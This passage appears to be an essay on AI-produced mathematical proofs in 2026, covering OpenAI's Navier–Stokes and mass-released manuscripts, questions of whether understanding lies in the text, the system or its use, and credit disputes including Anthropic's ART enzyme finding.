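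*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) summarises the theorem that, for any viscosity, some smooth external force confined to a limited region sets a resting fluid in motion and makes its speed grow without limit by time 1, while its total energy stays bounded. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow a force. The two without a force remain open.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean code compiled as expected and that few mathematicians think the result is wrong. Mathematicians were much less satisfied with the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, and James Maynard said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it.

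The Lean code is also not a translation of the manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues found one step where the manuscript uses four extra derivatives of a function to bound a result and the code needs five, because the two add up different series. In another step, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen believes the code does contain a solution and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. So mathematicians have strong evidence for the theorem, but no machine has checked the manuscript's argument, which they have been trying to read.

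Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, wrote a readable version of part of that argument. The flow swirls around an axis and keeps nearly the same shape while it shrinks. If λ is the square root of the time left before the singularity, then near the middle of the flow

width ∝ λ, height ∝ λ^(1−δ), speed ∝ λ^(−1−δ)

where δ is a positive number smaller than 1/200. When the time left falls to a hundredth of its value, λ falls to a tenth. The width and height of the core shrink about tenfold, so its volume shrinks about a thousandfold, and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy in the core falls about tenfold. This is how the speed can grow without limit even though the energy does not.

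This flow does not quite satisfy the equations, and the second half of the proof cancels most of the error by adding rapidly oscillating pulses. The pulses can do this only if the flow meets certain conditions. One is that κ, a quantity that depends on the swirl and on how sharply the velocity changes with distance from the axis, is greater than 2 in the region around the core. To show how a suitable core is possible, Lei and Ren introduce a simpler model of it with linear equations. In that model κ is above 3 at the edge of the core, and they compare the model with the full equations to show that the true value is at least 2.5. Before reading the long estimates, a reader can learn from the model why a certain flow along the axis, combined with a small, uneven swirl, is a good choice.

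OpenAI's manuscript contained the construction, but Lei and Ren present the linear model as new, so this explanation of the core came from the manuscript's readers. They write, "We claim no original mathematical contribution," but their explanation counts as one by Thurston's standard.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, and nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

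About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave at the end of November. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, because a sign error in a central argument also invalidated a construction that two of them relied on. It revised another fourteen. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof.

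Experts have made the most progress in understanding a proof about prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly 1/2. A proof of it would reveal a great deal about how the primes are distributed. OpenAI's model claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Until then, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists have worked out how the proof works, and that it needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". For him and his colleagues, the insight was in how the proof connected tools they already had.

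Dana Moshkovitz found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture much harder to follow, though she had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career. It implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent on the first evening. The central construction was a new code that she called "some alien craziness", and the manuscript cited earlier work without explaining why it could be used despite known obstacles. When she asked Astra for two basic properties of one part of the construction, it assembled them from claims throughout the paper. She suspected that a more natural code might give another proof.

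Some of the difficulty of understanding AI proofs may be stylistic. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* rely on. By this measure, proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and prompting did little to change this. The paper also cites earlier findings that AI proofs tend to be wordy and to use algebraic procedures rather than geometric ideas. Rewriting can make a proof less wordy, but it can't explain why a theorem is true if nobody has found the reason yet.

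In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. OpenAI had not yet shared the 1,147-page written proof, so outsiders could not rewrite it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee's comment on that proof: "we do not claim to fully understand". The physicists had good grounds for believing the theorem, and said openly that this was different from understanding the proof.

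### In the text, in the system or in its use

The insight can be said to be in the text in the sense that an ellipse is in the records of Mars's positions, though Kepler still had to find the ellipse. Lei and Ren worked from OpenAI's manuscript, which already contained much of what they explain. The border is likewise in the square of dots whether or not anybody notices it. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that even an expert may need help to find what a text contains. If Strevens is right that having a correct explanation is different from grasping it, we can say at most that the manuscript has one.

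Another answer is that the insight belongs to the system that found the proof. The best evidence would be the system using the same idea on a different problem, which has happened at least once. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) concerns fluids with no viscosity and no external force. Anthropic's models wrote the first version of the proof from drafts on two related problems, one with a force and one with weakened viscosity. Much of the argument for removing the force came from the work on weakened viscosity, where human prompts had guided the models. The models therefore applied an idea to a new case, as we would expect of anyone who understood it. But the drafts they worked from already contained the idea, and people had helped to develop it.

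A language model's weights don't change when it finds a proof. Unless its developers later train it on the proof, a fresh copy working on another problem has to find the idea again or read it somewhere. A mathematician who has had an insight normally keeps both the idea and the ability that produced it, whereas the system may keep the ability while the idea is left only in the text.

It is also hard to know how a model arrived at an idea. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, and a summary can be inaccurate, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was. In *Long runs of integers with small prime factors* (2026), a mathematician tried to test a model's account of its own proof. The paper is about runs of consecutive numbers like 48, 49 and 50, none of which has a prime factor above 7. He identified the main new idea as leaving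 some positions in the run uncovered and averaging over their contribution instead of dealing with each one. The model had described its argument as an adaptation of an idea from an earlier paper. When he gave it only an excerpt from another source, it offered a different argument for a similar bound, with a constant about 45 times smaller. The idea did not appear without its supposed source, which fits the model's account, but one further attempt can't rule out that the model would sometimes find the idea by itself.

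A third answer is that insight arises when a mathematician can use the idea elsewhere. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture about distances between points has already inspired further work. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) is a long argument produced with AI, and it treats finding out which of its ideas people can use elsewhere as a separate task. It predicts that a much shorter proof will follow once people understand the current one, with AI testing each proposed shortcut.

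Use alone is not enough, though, because mathematicians can use a result without knowing why it holds. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, took three properties of OpenAI's flow from statements in its manuscript, without verifying the construction. They then proved that a class of flows sharing features with it can't develop a singularity if the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. This is an advance and helps show what OpenAI's flow depends on, but it doesn't require understanding how the pulses work. Using the idea behind the proof, as we did in going from squares to cubes, would count.

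*Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* cites the mathematician David Madore's view that understanding is a human activity that computers cannot perform for us. He is right that a computer can't understand a proof for us, but neither can another person, and this doesn't rule out a machine understanding a proof for itself. If the test is using an idea elsewhere, then the models that applied an argument from one fluid problem to another have partly passed it, just as Lei and Ren passed a different part by explaining the core. Teaching human experts could be another test of a system, but a textbook can do that too.

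### Who deserves the credit

Several of these results also led to disputes about credit. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium Prize Problems. Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge and had used OpenAI's chatbot. He told NPR he suspected that the company or its agents knew more about the pair's approach than they admitted. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. Terence Tao worries that a rumour can now set off an AI effort that solves a problem before the original research has matured (quoted in Willison 2026). Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas secret. Thurston's theorems drove mathematicians out of a field because few people could learn from them, and secrecy would have a similar effect.

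A dispute in biology separates credit from understanding more clearly. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a huge database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual one. Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

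Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not published their findings. They had used Claude for the past three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raised the possibility that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team can't see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found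 the pattern too, more than a year earlier. No public evidence shows that his work reached the model.

Whether Mestre or Anthropic deserves credit depends on dates, publication and where each got their information. Training records could help settle this, and they would also matter for judging Claude's abilities. If the model had learned about the pattern from Mestre's drafts, noticing it again would be closer to remembering than to having an insight. But the model could still understand the pattern, as a student can understand what she reads in a textbook. And if Claude found the pattern independently, that would not show that it understood what the pattern was for.

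Nobody yet knows what ART does, or whether it can edit genes. Finding out what CRISPR does took twenty years. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues reported a strange series of repeats in a bacterium's DNA and said they did not know its biological significance. In 2005 other researchers reported that the stretches between such repeats often match the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 an experiment showed that these stretches protect bacteria from the viruses they match. Ishino's group deserves credit for finding the repeats, but the explanation came from people who asked what the repeats were for and tested the answer. A first test for ART would be to delete its repeats and see what changes in the virus or in the bacterium it infects. A biologist or a model that understood the system should be able to predict the result.
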